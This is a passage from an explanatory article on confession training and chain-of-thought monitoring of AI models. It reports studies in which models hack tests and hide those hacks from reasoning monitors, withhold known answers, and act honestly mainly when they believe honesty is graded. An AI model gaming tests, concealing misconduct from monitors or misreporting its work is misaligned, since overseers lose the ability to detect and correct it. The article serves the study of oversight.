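Confessions also follow a fixed format, and Barak and colleagues warn that a model might answer the questions honestly without mentioning a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) can reveal more because it isn't limited to those questions. In an early comparison, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the reasoning, though several of the tests looked for subtle influences on an answer rather than for misconduct. On some tests, confessions improved the monitor. They also worked when the model produced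 no written reasoning, so they could be a useful backup.

OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, because it used relatively little data and computing power. The method also reveals misconduct but does not prevent it. In the programming example above, training still favours the trick, although the model now reports using it.

### What happens when training penalises disclosure

A trainer could instead penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google did this by accident in one training run, when a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

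Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the frequency of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If we treat the 26% as an increase in the number of hacks, the monitor's position changed roughly like this:

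| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A monitor that relied on the reasoning could have caught at most 89% of the hacks at the start and 64% at the end. Someone who counted only suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the most likely cause of the decline. OpenAI had already found in 2025 that strongly supervising a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions while still misbehaving.

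OpenAI discovered that it, too, had mistakenly graded the reasoning of some models during training. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss in how well monitors could read those models' reasoning, though it doesn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. The amount of grading pressure probably matters, and OpenAI still expects that enough of it would make the reasoning less reliable.

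### Where the comparison with people holds and where it breaks

Google's penalty discouraged disclosure much as the prosecution of Dutch air traffic controllers did. Confession training and immunity in aviation are both meant to make disclosure safe.

A coach can only promise a player who reports a headache that she will get her place back, but someone training a model can guarantee that the score for its confession won't affect the reward for its answer, by writing a program that leaves that score out of the calculation. This works even if the model trusts no one, because training depends on the rewards the model actually receives.

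A developer can also act on a model's confession without penalizing the model. When a model admits that its code only tricks the tests, the developer can throw the code away and leave the model's reward unchanged, whereas a sports club has to rest a player who admits to a concussion.

This advantage lasts only as long as developers don't penalise the model for what it confesses. The ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions, like other monitoring tools, may lose their value if developers use them to train away bad behaviour. Such training rewards a model that stops misbehaving, but it also rewards one that keeps misbehaving and stops confessing. Developers will be strongly tempted to train this way, because a company that learns about misconduct will want to correct it.

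Companies can also break the separation by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes repeated errors of this kind at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding such errors, but OpenAI's own account shows that it had made them too. These incidents involved written reasoning rather than confessions, but they show that a precise rule can still fail in a large training system.

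Even if the rewards stay separate, both adjust the same model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) argues that training a model to confess could therefore affect its ordinary work. The paper proposes putting the honest reporter in an additional component that developers switch off while the model answers. The concern is plausible because, in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, rewarding models for spotting buggy programs changed how the models judged correct ones.

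Another difference is that researchers can examine a model's internal activity, while a club doctor can't examine a silent player's thoughts. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a model that still answered logic puzzles honestly, then applied it to ten versions that had almost stopped giving the honest answer. The classifier could still largely tell the two kinds of puzzle apart, so the models had kept the information but rarely reported it. A method that works on small models and logic puzzles may not work on a large model's account of a week's programming.

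A model may also be honest only when it expects honesty to be rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) studied a version of an OpenAI model from late in training after giving it different beliefs about what its grader rewarded. The model broke its promises in 9% of cases when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, far less often than when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. A request for a confession is a strong hint that somebody is grading honesty, so developers also need to check what models tell users in ordinary reports, where that hint is missing.
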